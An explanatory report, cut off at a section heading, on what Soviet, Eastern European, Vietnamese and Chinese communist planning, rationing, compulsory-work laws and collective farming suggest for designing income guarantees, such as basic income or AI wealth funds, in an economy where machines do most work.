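# What twentieth-century communist planning teaches about distributing income when machines do the work

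## What is being compared?

Under central planning, a state agency decides what enterprises produce and which inputs they receive. The Soviet Union ran its economy this way from 1928, when its first five-year plan began, until the country dissolved in 1991. After the Second World War, the communist governments of Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Albania introduced the same system, and China adopted much of it in the 1950s. Yugoslavia moved instead towards market socialism, which combines public ownership of firms with markets for consumer goods and labour.

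A post-labour economy is one in which machines do most production and wages no longer support most people. No country has one, but progress in artificial intelligence has made the idea a political subject. By 2026, senators, presidents and heads of AI companies were proposing ways to share the income from the machines. Anyone designing such a scheme has to decide who owns the machines, who receives the output and what will still motivate people to act well. Communist governments had to decide the same things for whole countries, and there are decades of evidence on how their answers worked. Few scholars have compared communist economies with a post-labour one.

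### How a Soviet-type economy worked

The state owned the factories, mines, railways and most of the shops, and appointed the people who ran them. Enterprise profits and a turnover tax (a levy mostly on consumer goods) supplied most of the state's revenue. *A Survey of Economic Planning in the USSR* (CIA, 1957) names investment and defence as the main uses of this revenue. Citizens received no dividend, although in law the public owned nearly everything.

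The planning agency was Gosplan, the State Planning Committee. *Soviet Planning* (Kushnirsky, 1982) dates its creation to February 1921. Kushnirsky had worked at one of Gosplan's research institutes for almost 14 years before he emigrated. The government was partly restoring markets when Gosplan began, and the agency's first national outline, for 1925–26, was modest. By Kushnirsky's time, a plan filled dozens of volumes and even covered the activities of prisoners.

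The top Soviet leaders set the goals. The CIA analysts wrote that Stalin made the major decisions himself, and that after his death probably no more than six senior party leaders made them. Gosplan worked out the flows of coal, metal, power and machinery needed to meet the goals. A five-year plan stated the goals in general terms. The annual plan, divided into quarters, gave managers detailed orders, and their careers depended on fulfilling them.

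In *Material Balances*, Linz describes three stages in making an annual plan. Gosplan first sent provisional targets, called "control figures", down through the hierarchy to each enterprise. The enterprises replied with lists of the inputs they would need. Gosplan then balanced planned output against those needs, one good at a time.

Soviet planners gave priority to coal, metallurgy, oil, electric power, defence and a few branches of engineering, and the rest of the economy received what was left. Around the time of Stalin's death, the Council of Ministers itself decided the uses of more than 1,600 products, known as funded commodities, while ministries and managers arranged the distribution of lesser goods. The CIA analysts found the nearest American parallel in the Second World War, when the US government allocated vital materials directly because it wanted definite numbers of ships and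 tanks. Soviet planning was likewise designed for fast industrial growth and a strong military, rather than for sharing things out, and the analysts judged that each five-year plan up to 1957 treated consumption as a cost of production.

### A balance for steel

The matching device was the material balance, an account of where a good comes from and where it goes, kept in tonnes or metres and not in money. In a market, a shortage of steel raises its price until some buyers drop out and some producers make more. Soviet planners left the price alone and changed the quantities. Linz gives the condition that each good had to meet:

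output + stocks + imports = use by industry + use by households + exports

The CIA's layout adds lines for the stocks and reserves planned for the end of the period. The balance below uses this layout, with invented figures in millions of tonnes.

| Steel | First draft | Balanced plan |
|---|---|---|
| Output this year | 100 | 100 |
| Stocks from last year | 6 | 6 |
| Imports | 4 | 5 |
| **All sources** | **110** | **111** |
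| Machine-building | 60 | 57 |
| Construction | 40 | 40 |
| Goods for households | 8 | 4 |
| Exports | 4 | 4 |
| Stocks at year's end | 6 | 6 |
| **All uses** | **118** | **111** |

Most of the figures for uses come from norms, which are standard amounts of an input per unit of output. If the norm is 2 tonnes of steel per machine and the plan calls for 30 million machines, machine-building needs 60 million tonnes. The first draft of the plan is 8 million tonnes short. To close the gap, the planners cut the norm to 1.9 tonnes, which saves 3 million, buy 1 million more abroad, and halve the steel for household goods, which saves the last 4 million. All three moves were standard. Soviet planners took their norms for materials from a selected group of the most efficient plants, so an ordinary plant had to manage with less than it was used to, and they cut low-priority uses first. The plan now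 balances on paper, but a real factory may not be able to build the machine with 1.9 tonnes.

Raising steel output instead would have caused shortages elsewhere. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes 0.05 tonnes of steel in machinery. Another 8 million tonnes of steel then needs 8 million tonnes of coal, which needs 0.4 million tonnes of steel, which needs more coal again. Each round is smaller than the last, and the extra steel adds up to 8 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 8.42 million tonnes. The calculation is simple with two goods, but Kushnirsky reports that Gosplan prepared some 400 balances for the five-year plan of 1981–85 and more than 2,000 for the single year 1981. A change in one balance could force corrections in a great many others. The socialist calculation debate is an old dispute over whether any planner could do this well.

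The method spread with the system to East Germany, where balance sheets of sources and uses were also the main method of planning, according to a paper on East German industry published by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO).

Households were partly outside this system. Soviet workers earned money wages and spent them mostly in state shops, where they were free to buy or not. The CIA analysts called this "something of an anomaly" in a system that allocated goods directly to enterprises. Peasants also sold food at something like market prices on collective-farm markets, which made up 10 to 12 percent of retail trade. The state set shop prices and seldom raised them, even when demand far exceeded supply, so shortages usually meant longer queues. A Soviet family therefore had a money income much as a Western family did, but what it could buy depended on the amount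 entered for household goods in balances like the one above.

### Marx's two phases

Soviet doctrine treated the wage as temporary, a view based on Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 notes on the draft programme of the German workers' party. The draft promised workers the "undiminished" proceeds of their labour. Marx replied that no society could pay that out. It must first set aside what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, expand production and insure against accidents, and then what it needs for administration, schools, health services and people who cannot work. Individual workers receive only the remainder.

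In the first phase of communist society, as it emerges from capitalism, workers receive the remainder according to the work they do. Each worker gets a certificate for the hours worked, minus a deduction for the common funds, and exchanges it for goods that took the same amount of labour to make. Someone who works 40 hours, 10 of which go to the common funds, can draw goods that took 30 hours to make. Marx did not consider this fully fair, because a stronger worker earns more, and a worker with children has less per head than an equal worker without them. He called such defects inevitable at that stage.

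In the higher phase of communism, what people consume no longer depends on their work, and society can adopt the rule "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" Marx wrote that this could happen only once people were no longer subordinated to the division of labour, work had become "life's prime want" instead of just a means of living, and production had grown enough to make wealth abundant.

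No communist state claimed to have met those conditions in full. The higher phase was the official goal, and in the meantime people worked for wages. An income guarantee, meaning any scheme that assures everyone a livelihood without requiring work, looks most like Marx's higher phase (this report draws that likeness, not Marx's commentators). But nearly all the evidence comes from societies that considered themselves in the first phase or on the way to it. Those societies did provide some things without regard to work, mainly the schools, health care and support for people unable to work that Marx's deductions were meant to fund.

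Marx also thought it a mistake to put the main stress on distribution. He argued that who gets the consumer goods follows from who owns the means of production. Today's proposals divide along much the same line. Some would share out income and leave ownership as it is, while others would share out ownership.

### Four kinds of income guarantee

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the current proposals into four groups and rank them by how much control over capital each gives citizens. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, and Trammell and Ho also include full robotics in the term. They consider only the form in which people would receive the money, not how the state would raise it, so the choice resembles the argument over whether to give people cash or food stamps.

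Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. It is the best-known of the four, and Trammell and Ho count Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton among its supporters. Musk speaks of "universal high income", but Trammell and Ho think this need not be a separate scheme, because a UBI fixed as a share of national output would become a high income if output exploded. More than 1,000 people have signed The AI Pledge for Humanity, which presents UBI as a dividend on a shared technological inheritance. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, says that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, and that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for it (Knight 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*).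 He also wants tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance for people forced into worse-paid jobs (Hogg 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*).

Universal basic services means giving people necessities such as housing, food and transport for free instead of giving them cash. Trammell and Ho describe it as a Nordic welfare state extended to food and housing, and say it is rarely proposed. Partial versions have more supporters. Former US labour secretary Robert Reich, whom Knight also quotes, lists wealth taxes to fund childcare, elder care and health care among the ways to redistribute AI's gains.

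Under universal basic capital (UBC), each citizen receives capital assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, and lives wholly or partly from the returns. The state may limit how far people can sell these assets, since someone who sells them all and spends the money loses the income. Knight reports that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, has moved towards this idea. According to Knight, by May 2026 Altman no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough and favoured either "universal basic compute" or a public wealth fund, so that citizens would hold a stake in what AI earns.

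A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns may be paid to citizens or spent on services. Such funds have a long record outside the communist world. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) traces them to Texas in the mid-nineteenth century, where the proceeds of land sales paid for schools. Norway's fund, which dates from 1990 and invests the country's oil revenue, now manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Alaska's fund pays its residents in cash, while Norway's helps pay for public services, which, as Trammell and Ho note, makes it closer to universal basic services. A fund is a way of owning capital, and it can finance either of the first two schemes. When it pays every citizen from the profits of publicly owned capital, the payment is a social dividend.

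Most of the political activity in 2026 has concerned funds. In June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to put half of the largest American AI companies into public ownership (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The fund would first pay dividends to everyone and later finance health care, education and housing (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock*, 2026). President Trump said the same month that the government might take stakes in AI companies. In one version, OpenAI would donate the shares and Anthropic would stay out (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). In Britain the member of parliament Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines as well as share the wealth (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026).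 Zuckerman reports a warning from economists of both left and right that wealth funds normally invest a surplus, while the United States runs a deficit and would have to borrow. That warning applies to a fund that buys its shares, but much less to Sanders's plan, which would collect a tax in stock.

### When a lesson carries over

None of these four schemes is central planning. Putting half of OpenAI's stock in a public fund would make the state a very large shareholder, but OpenAI would still choose its products and set their prices, and no agency would plan their supply and use. The Soviet state, for its part, required people to work and paid them wages. The schemes and the Soviet system have only some things in common: public ownership of capital, livelihoods that depend on the state, and a weaker tie between what people do and what they get.

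So a resemblance between a Soviet institution and a modern proposal establishes little. The rest of this report applies a historical lesson only if the cause behind it still operates when machines do the work. For example, making steel takes coal and mining coal takes steel whether people or machines do the work, so automation doesn't remove the interdependence that the steel balance had to handle. But that interdependence caused trouble for Gosplan because planners, rather than markets, set quantities. That cause is absent in an economy that pays a UBI and keeps its markets, but it would return in one that abolished markets because its machines seemed able to replace them.

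The result is different for labour. The CIA analysts observed that from 1928 on, Soviet leaders made up for disappointing productivity by bringing more people into industry than they had planned. That policy depended on a supply of new workers, so we can learn very little from it about factories that need none. If planning failed because workers saw no reason to work hard, automation removes that cause in factories, though perhaps not in raising children, governing or nursing the sick, if people still do those things.

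Political causes need the most care. In every country listed above, one party controlled the state and voters could not remove it. Automation alone neither cures the bad outcomes this caused nor brings them back. Whether they recur depends on who governs the country that owns the machines.

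## Who received what in a planned economy, and on what conditions?

Soviet law gave every able-bodied adult a right to a job and a duty to take one, but it did not promise people of working age an income without work. Most other communist constitutions paired the same right and duty.

Article 12 of the 1936 Soviet constitution called work a duty and quoted the maxim "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" (translation from 17 Moments in Soviet History, *The Stalin Constitution*). It continued, "From each according to his ability, to each according to his work." This replaced "needs" with "work" in Marx's slogan for the higher phase of communism, making it the rule of the first phase.

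Later articles of the *1936 Constitution of the USSR* (Bucknell University, 1936) guaranteed employment, with pay according to the quantity and quality of the work. They also promised support in old age and sickness, free medical care, free education up to university, and stipends for most students. Heinrich's *The Generosity of Social Welfare Programmes in the Soviet Union* lists pensions for the old, the disabled and survivors among the main programmes. So the state owed support to people who could not work and to most students, but other healthy adults had to have a job.

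### Guaranteed jobs and compulsory work

The Soviet state paid unemployment benefit in the 1920s. On 9 October 1930 the labour commissariat told insurance offices to stop, because industry was short of workers. Its decree, *End of Unemployment Benefits* (1930), ordered labour exchanges to send the unemployed to work immediately, outside their own trades if necessary, beginning with those entitled to benefit. Eleven days later the party's Central Committee announced that unemployment no longer existed. According to the International Institute of Social History's *Liquidation of Unemployment*, which draws on the historian Wendy Goldman, people who registered as unemployed from then on had a right to a job but not to compensation, and the exchanges struck off anyone who refused work. Another decree, *Reorganization of the Labor Market*, gave officials three days to place each person who registered.

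*Soviet Society and Law* (Callum, 1995) concludes from a history of enforcement that the law backed the duty to work much more firmly than the right to work. Someone who lost a job, for example for political reasons, could not demand a particular post or compensation, while someone who avoided work could be punished. In the late 1930s the state made it a crime to miss work without an excuse or to quit without permission. *Anti-Parasite Law* (Siegelbaum) dates the repeal of those measures to 1956.

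Several smaller Soviet republics passed laws against "parasites" from 1957, and Russia issued its own decree on 4 May 1961, the same year the party promised that many goods would eventually be free. Under the Russian decree, *Law Against Parasites* (1961), a local court could banish people who avoided "socially useful work" to a designated place for two to five years. The court could also confiscate property they had not gained by labour and make them work in exile, and they could not appeal. Workmates could also vote to banish someone, subject to confirmation by the local council. The person had to be warned first.

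The decree covered more than idleness. It applied to people who drew "unearned income" from a plot of land, a car or living space, and to people who held a job for appearance's sake while doing business on the side. Callum describes an engineer at a steelworks who took a badly paid job as a watchman and stableman to have time to breed rabbits for sale. A court exiled him for five years. A couple in Barnaul got the same sentence after building up a small farm on their plot, with cows, pigs and bees, and hiring help. Courts also exiled traders who resold foreigners' clothes and the leaders of illegal religious groups. Many of these people worked hard. In Ryazan province, officials told one collective farm to banish at least four to eight people, on the grounds that it had never used the decree.

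The best-known defendant was the poet Joseph Brodsky, who was 23 and had published very little when a Leningrad court first heard his case. The journalist Frida Vigdorova recorded the hearing in *The trial of Joseph Brodsky, 18 February 1964 (excerpt)*. The judge asked why he had not been working. Brodsky answered that he had been writing poems and had contracts with a publisher for translations. He had also spent a year operating a milling machine in a factory and had worked on geological expeditions. The judge asked whether the contracts brought in enough to live on, and then who had ranked him among poets. Brodsky said no one had, and asked who had ranked him as a member of the human race. The court sent him for a psychiatric examination, partly to find out whether illness would prevent forced labour.

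The court sentenced Brodsky to five years of exile and hard labour. He shovelled manure in a village near the Arctic Circle until the authorities released him after a year and a half, according to the Hoover Institution. By ordinary standards he had been working all along, but not in a job the court recognised.

The procedure later became more regular. In September 1965 the state ended workmates' power to pass sentence. By the mid-1970s the police gave a person without work an official warning and a month to find a job, then decided whether to seek criminal charges. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Five Official Documents, ’75-77 (47.17)* (2021) reproduces the rule. Siegelbaum notes that the state used these laws against dissidents who had already been fired. The offence stayed in Russia's criminal code until 1991.

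Anyone who cites idle Soviet workers as an argument against a UBI has to take account of these laws. A Soviet worker who turned up and did little could often keep the wage, while one who stayed at home risked prosecution. A UBI reverses both conditions. People may stay at home, and an employer has less reason to keep someone who does nothing, since that person will still have an income after leaving. Slack work in Soviet factories is therefore evidence about compulsory, secure jobs. It tells us much less about what people do when they are free not to work. (Callum and Siegelbaum do not discuss basic income, so this inference is not theirs.)

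Young people whose parents supported them were closer to UBI recipients. Callum reports that 26,000 Ukrainians who finished secondary school in 1957 had not started work by the end of the year. He explains that the number of pupils in the upper grades had grown more than fivefold in nine years, but universities had not kept up, and only about a fifth of those who finished could go straight on to higher education. Many of the rest held out for a professional career and did not want a factory job in the meantime. Some people who could live without working did turn down available jobs, as critics of UBI would expect. But these were school-leavers a few months after graduation who depended on their parents' goodwill, so their behaviour is weak evidence about adults with an assured income for life.

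The parasite cases bear more directly on schemes that would pay people only if they do something useful, such as caring for relatives or volunteering, because someone has to decide which activities count. A democratic government would probably be far more generous than the Leningrad court, but it would still have to decide whether an unpublished poet qualifies.

### What a wage could buy

Housing, like shop goods, was cheap but hard to get. Rent took a small part of a family's income, but families waited years for a flat from the city or an employer. Many enterprises also ran nurseries, holiday homes and canteens, so a change of job could affect a family's housing and childcare as well as its pay.

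The tie to the workplace was closest during the rationing of the early 1930s. In 1931 the Politburo, the party's top committee, set up a single national ration system for bread, sugar, tea, oil, butter, meat and eggs. Workers bought these goods in closed shops and canteens that admitted only people registered at their enterprise. By 1933 two thirds of people in Moscow and 58 percent in Leningrad used closed shops. Anyone who lost a job could therefore lose access to cheap food as well as the wage.

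People without access to closed shops had to pay more. State "commercial" shops, which sold outside the ration system, charged two to four times as much, and food also cost more on the collective-farm markets. A rouble was therefore worth two to four times as much to someone with a place in a closed shop as to someone who had to use a commercial shop. Another chain, Torgsin, took only foreign currency, gold and other valuables, which the state used to buy machinery abroad. The state ended bread rationing at the start of 1935, food rationing in October, and the last rationing of manufactured goods on 1 January 1936.

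Coupons came back in the late 1980s as the planned economy broke down. In 1990 the government of Soviet Belarus issued a "consumer's card" with tear-off coupons worth between 20 and 300 roubles. Shoppers had to hand over coupons as well as money for certain goods. Employers gave out the cards with wages, and their accounts departments had to stamp them. The government was in effect rationing the right to spend, because people had more roubles than the shops had goods to sell them.

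Vietnam used coupons for much longer. The communist North had introduced ration books for rice around 1960, and from 1975 to 1986 the state distributed most goods this way throughout the reunited country. The rice ration varied with age and occupation:

| Recipient | Rice per month |
|---|---|
| One-year-old child | 3 kg |
| Farmer | 11–15 kg |
| Government worker | 13 kg |
| Manual labourer | 13–19 kg |
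| Soldier | 21 kg |

These differences partly reflected need, since a labourer eats more than a clerk, but they also reflected rank. A senior official could buy 6 kg of pork a month and an ordinary citizen 1.5 kg. Ministers held "A" coupons, deputy ministers "B" and heads of departments "C", and the best shops in Hanoi admitted only coupon holders of the right grade. In a popular rhyme, one shopping street belonged to the emperor and his mandarins, another to flattering courtiers, and the pavements to "the heroic people".

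In Vietnam, even a valid coupon did not guarantee food. People queued and sometimes found nothing left when their turn came, and by the end of the month many had to buy on the black market. Prices there were high, and by 1980 a wage was worth only about half what it had been in 1978. The state had promised everyone specific goods, but it could not deliver more than the country grew or imported.

### Favours

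Soviet citizens also got scarce goods through *blat*, which Ledeneva (1998), in *Russia's Economy of Favours*, defines as the use of personal contacts to obtain goods and services under rationing. Suppose a shop assistant puts aside a pair of boots for a dentist, who later sees the assistant's child ahead of other patients. Neither has paid a bribe, and both would probably call it helping a friend, but the boots and the appointment belonged to the state.

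Ledeneva describes such exchanges as favours of access in a later lecture, Baltic Worlds' *Economies of favors or corrupt societies* (2014). Someone who controlled access to something public gave that access to a friend. Often the friend was entitled to it anyway and only skipped the wait. Ledeneva notes that a Russian proverb, which advises having a hundred friends rather than a hundred roubles, took on a practical meaning when goods were scarce.

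In her view, blat made access somewhat more equal, because an ordinary family with useful friends could get things that would otherwise have gone only to officials. People without such friends saw it as unfair, with good reason. If there are 50 pairs of boots for 80 buyers, 30 people go without, and favours only change which 30. Favours could also prolong a shortage, because the people who controlled access benefited from the shortage.

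Blat depended on scarcity and on someone with discretion over who was served. Both can exist without communism, and Ledeneva suggests that favours of access may matter in any system where the state controls something people need. She does not discuss universal basic services, but a programme that offered too few good flats would also let housing officials trade access for favours. A cash payment gives officials less opportunity to do this, as long as recipients can spend it in shops open to everyone.

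### How unequal were incomes?

The Soviet Union was one of the most equal societies on record in terms of money income. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) estimates the share of Russian income that went to the best-paid people from 1905 onwards. For the Soviet period, it relies mainly on official surveys of earnings and household income.

| Share of all income | 1905 | Soviet period | Since the mid-1990s |
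|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent | 45–50% | 20–25% | 45–50% |
| Top 1 percent | just under 20% | 4–5% | about 16–26% |

If the top 1 percent receive 5 percent of all income, they earn on average five times the national mean, and at 20 percent they earn twenty times the mean. The 1905 figures are rough, because they come from projections tsarist officials made for an income tax they never introduced, but the drop is too large to be explained by this imprecision. In 1990–91 the poorer half of Russians still received about 30 percent of all income, but by 1996 their share was less than 10 percent.

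Novokmet and colleagues give two reasons for the low Soviet figures. The state abolished nearly all private income from capital, which makes up a large part of top incomes elsewhere, and it compressed the pay scale. The compression varied. Differences widened between 1925 and 1956, mostly under Stalin, then narrowed until 1980. The first of the two reasons matters more for a post-labour economy. If a few people owned the machines, equal wages would do little to limit inequality, because wages would be a small part of income. (Novokmet and colleagues do not apply their findings to automation.)

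Income figures do not capture the benefits officials got through special shops and holiday homes, and Novokmet and colleagues say they have no way to measure these benefits. They think some members of the top 1 percent may have had a standard of living substantially more than four or five times the average, though probably much lower than that of the rich before 1917 or after 1991.

In an example with invented numbers, an official earns 400 roubles a month and a worker earns 200. Each spends a twentieth of that on meat, so the official spends 20 roubles and the worker 10. The official shops in a closed store, where meat costs 2 roubles a kilogram, and takes home 10 kg. The worker finds the ordinary state shop empty, pays 5 roubles a kilogram at the collective-farm market, and takes home 2 kg. The official gets five times as much meat as the worker, but a survey of incomes would show only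 that the official earns twice as much.

A family's money income also leaves out free schooling and medical care, but this omission could have the opposite effect. If everyone received the same quality of both, real living standards were more equal than wages suggest. Better clinics and schools for the privileged would weaken that effect.

Shortage also lowered the value of everyone's income. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that average real income in Russia rose by 41 percent between 1989 and 2016, but add that the increase might be 70 percent or more if the estimate accounted for shortages and queues at the end of the Soviet period. A family that spent its Saturday queuing for shoes was worse off than one that bought the same shoes in ten minutes, but an income survey would not show the difference.

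Access could also outlast the planned economy. Eliot Borenstein, who writes on Russian culture, points out that children of privileged families often inherited their parents' connections. He reports a common complaint that people who had access before 1991 ended up with money and property afterwards.

### When money grows faster than goods

Forced saving happens when households want to spend money but cannot find anything to buy at the set prices. Suppose households earn 100 roubles in the first year and spend it all on 100 units of goods at 1 rouble each. Incomes then rise by 10 percent a year and the supply of goods by 2 percent, while the state keeps the price at 1 rouble.

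| Year | Income | Goods on sale | Unspent this year | Unspent in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 110 | 102 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 121 | 104 | 17 | 25 |
| 3 | 133 | 106 | 27 | 52 |

In the first year households try to buy 110 units but find only 102. With free prices, sellers would charge 110 ÷ 102, or about 1.08 roubles, and everybody could buy at that price. With the price fixed at 1 rouble, households are left with 8 roubles they cannot spend, and queues, coupons, rank and friends determine who gets the 102 units. In either case, households have 10 percent more money but together can consume only 2 percent more. Fixing the price changes who gets the goods and adds hours of queuing.

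The problem grows because households keep their unspent roubles. In year 3 they have 158 roubles, made up of 133 from that year's income and 25 left over from earlier years, but there are only 106 units to buy. If the state then freed prices and everyone tried to spend everything, the price would jump to about 1.49 roubles (158 ÷ 106). If prices had been free all along, it would have been about 1.25.

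In practice, Soviet households spent some of their extra money on the collective-farm and black markets, which pushed up prices there, and they would have saved part of their income in any case. Producers also caused much of the shortage by hoarding materials. In 1990 Russian households held financial assets, mostly savings accounts, worth 70 to 80 percent of a year's national income, but that total does not separate forced saving from voluntary saving.

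Inflation then destroyed nearly all the value of these savings. Novokmet and colleagues calculate that consumer prices rose almost 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996. Most of the increase came from the new money that the authorities kept issuing while output collapsed. Even if households had spent all their savings within one year, prices would have risen only a few times over. Families had accepted these roubles for years on the understanding that they could spend them later, but most of the roubles never bought anything.

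### Cash or services in kind?

Novokmet and colleagues do not make the connection, but the same arithmetic applies to a UBI, even if machines do the work and the public owns them. Suppose a government raises everyone's payment so that total spending grows by 10 percent while the supply of goods grows by 2 percent. If prices are free, they rise by about 8 percent, and people on average can buy 2 percent more. If the government freezes prices instead, the queues and favours of the first year in the table return.

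A UBI paid for by taxes mostly moves spending from one group to another, so total spending need not outrun supply. The risk arises when the government creates money to fund the payments, or promises a fixed sum that the economy cannot match. A UBI set as a share of national output, which Trammell and Ho consider, avoids the second problem because it rises by 2 percent when output rises by 2 percent. It would also fall if output fell, which people who live on it might find hard to accept.

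In the early 1990s, pensions and low wages in Russia did not keep up with inflation, which Novokmet and colleagues name as a main reason why the poorer half's share of income collapsed. People living on a cash guarantee would, like those pensioners, have no wage to renegotiate, so the rule for adjusting the payment to prices would matter as much as its initial size.

Benefits in kind protected Russians from inflation better than money did. Savings that families had in the bank in 1990 lost nearly all their value, but families living in state flats kept them and from 1992 could become the owners free of charge. This is an argument for giving people some necessities directly, especially housing, instead of relying on cash for everything.

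But the Soviet and Vietnamese records also show that when services are provided in kind, somebody has to decide how large a flat is, who gets the one near the park and how long others wait. The worse the shortage, the more those decisions matter, and the more they tend to follow rank and friendship. Cash leaves such choices to the buyer, provided there are goods to buy and prices can move. A country could combine the two by providing services it can supply to everyone, such as schooling and basic medical care, and giving people cash for the rest.

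If machines increased the output of goods as fast as the payments grew, the gap in the table would close for goods they can mass-produce, but not for things they cannot make more of, such as flats in the centre of Moscow. A government that held rents there far below what people were willing to pay would still have a waiting list, even if food and clothes cost almost nothing.

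## What happened to work effort when pay did not depend on it?

People worked less well when they could not keep what their extra work produced, and China's collective farms are the clearest case. A guaranteed payment on top of wages has had a much smaller effect on effort in the trials held so far. Soviet factories are a poor example of either arrangement, because most of their workers were paid by the piece.

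### Soviet piece rates

A worker on piece rates earns a set sum for each item. The Soviet state adopted this system widely with the first five-year plan in 1928, and about three quarters of Soviet workers were still on it in 1956. Workers earned the basic wage for meeting their quota and a higher rate for items beyond it, and that rate rose further as output increased.

Suppose the quota is 1,000 items a month and the basic wage is 100 roubles. A worker gets 15 kopecks for each of the next 100 items and 20 for each of the 100 after that, so someone who makes 1,200 items earns 135 roubles. If the quota were 1,200, the same worker would earn only 100 roubles. An easy quota could be worth as much to a worker as extra effort. Managers needed to keep their workers, so they often set quotas low or adjusted the output figures. In engineering, bonuses commonly doubled the basic wage.

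The system also required a great deal of paperwork. The historian Donald Filtzer describes a machinist in the 1930s who completed 1,424 pieces of work across 484 different tasks in one month. To calculate the machinist's pay of 1,389 roubles, the factory had to spend 309 roubles processing 2,885 documents with some 8,500 signatures.

Between 1956 and 1962 the government tried to repair the system. It raised basic wages so that workers would depend less on bonuses, and it raised quotas, by 65 percent in engineering. It also cut the number of pay scales and almost abolished the rising rates. By August 1962 the share of workers on piece rates had fallen to 60.5 percent. Industrial workers produced an average of 169 percent of their quotas before the reform and 120 percent by October 1963.

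Many managers evaded the new rules because they could not run a factory by them. The reform put machine-tool operators in a low pay grade, and at one factory some 30 machines stood idle because nobody would take the job. Materials often arrived late in the month, so factories did much of their work in a rush at the end, and managers needed overtime pay and bonuses to get workers to do it. Filtzer thinks irregular supplies are a large part of why no formal bonus system could work.

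Soviet planners relied on incentive pay throughout. A worker might still put in little effort because the steel had not arrived, the quota was easy, or there was nothing in the shops to spend a bonus on.

### Free meals in China

China's communes weakened the link between work and livelihood much further. In the autumn of 1958 the government organised peasants into communes and pressed them to eat in communal canteens, under the slogan "free meals for all members". Liu and Wen's *Revisiting the Causes of China's Great Leap Famine after 50 Years* reports that 3.4 million canteens opened within two months and that about 90 percent of rural people belonged to one by the end of the year. Households no longer received their own grain after the harvest, and officials took tables and kitchenware from their homes. At first the communes also paid a wage. But by the end of the 1950s peasants received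 no wages or cash rewards for effort, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015).

China's grain output fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960. Estimates of the deaths in the famine of 1959–61 range from 16.5 to 45 million. Economists disagree about what caused the bad harvests and what caused the deaths, so the figures alone do not establish that peasants stopped working once food was free and then starved.

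The poor harvests had several causes besides weak effort. Lin and Yang, in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*, note that about 41 million workers left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. In 1959 officials also cut the area sown with grain by nearly 10 percent because they believed greatly exaggerated reports of the previous harvest. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, also blame planners for taking resources from farming to speed up industrialisation.

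In *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961* (Lin, 1990), Justin Yifu Lin attributes the crisis mainly to the loss of the right to leave a collective. Lin argues that because it is hard to check how carefully people do farm work such as weeding, a collective depends on its members' self-discipline. As long as families are free to withdraw, members have a reason not to shirk, because the hard workers may leave and the collective may fall apart. This threat disappeared when membership became compulsory in the autumn of 1958.

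Productivity fell in 1959 and stayed low until 1978, long after the canteens had closed. That pattern fits a lasting cause, such as compulsory membership, better than a temporary one, such as free meals. But W. Bentley MacLeod argued that a collective may need to make leaving costly, since otherwise people can shirk and then quit, and James Kung found little evidence that peasants had really been free to leave before 1958.

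Lin and Yang stress that Lin's hypothesis is about the harvest, not the famine. Peasants remained in compulsory collectives for almost two decades after 1961 without another famine on that scale. Chang and Wen argued in 1997 that the canteens were the main cause of the deaths, because people who had been told that food was free and unlimited ate too much and wasted more. Liu and Wen defend this view, citing the economist Xue Muqiao's estimate that rural people overconsumed 17.5 million tonnes of grain in the first year, about 11 percent of their supply. In Sichuan the death rate more than doubled in 1958, although the countryside had more grain per head than the year before. The famine ended in the second half of 1961, just after the canteens closed, although rural grain consumption was then at its lowest.

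Lin and Yang reply that most communes opened their canteens in October or November 1958, just as the harvest came in, so people could hardly have eaten six or twelve months' grain by December. The canteens spread across the country, yet the death rate fell that year in 16 of 28 provinces. It rose in the cities, which had no communal canteens. Chang and Wen also found more deaths in 1960 in provinces where more people ate in canteens, but those provinces may have had the most zealous leaders, who shipped out the most grain.

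Meng and colleagues found that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass deaths. They blame the shortages in some places on how the state collected grain. It set each region's delivery in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions.

In an example with invented numbers, officials expect village A to grow 400 kg of grain per person and village B 240 kg. They plan to leave each village 200 kg per person, so they order A to deliver 200 kg per person and B 40 kg. Both harvests then come in a quarter below expectations.

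| Grain per person | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 kg | 240 kg |
| Delivery fixed in advance | 200 kg | 40 kg |
| Actual harvest | 300 kg | 180 kg |
| Left to eat | 100 kg | 140 kg |

Areas with better farmland end up with less food. This matches Meng and colleagues' finding that death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per head. They estimate that the rule accounts for 32 to 43 percent of all famine deaths. Other causes, including the canteens, may explain the rest.

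Villagers can starve under a rigid delivery rule however hard they work, so much of the catastrophe had causes other than low effort. The canteens are also a poor test of an income guarantee, because the people who ate there could not cook at home, keep a crop or leave the village. The reform two decades later provides much better evidence on effort.

### The return to household farming

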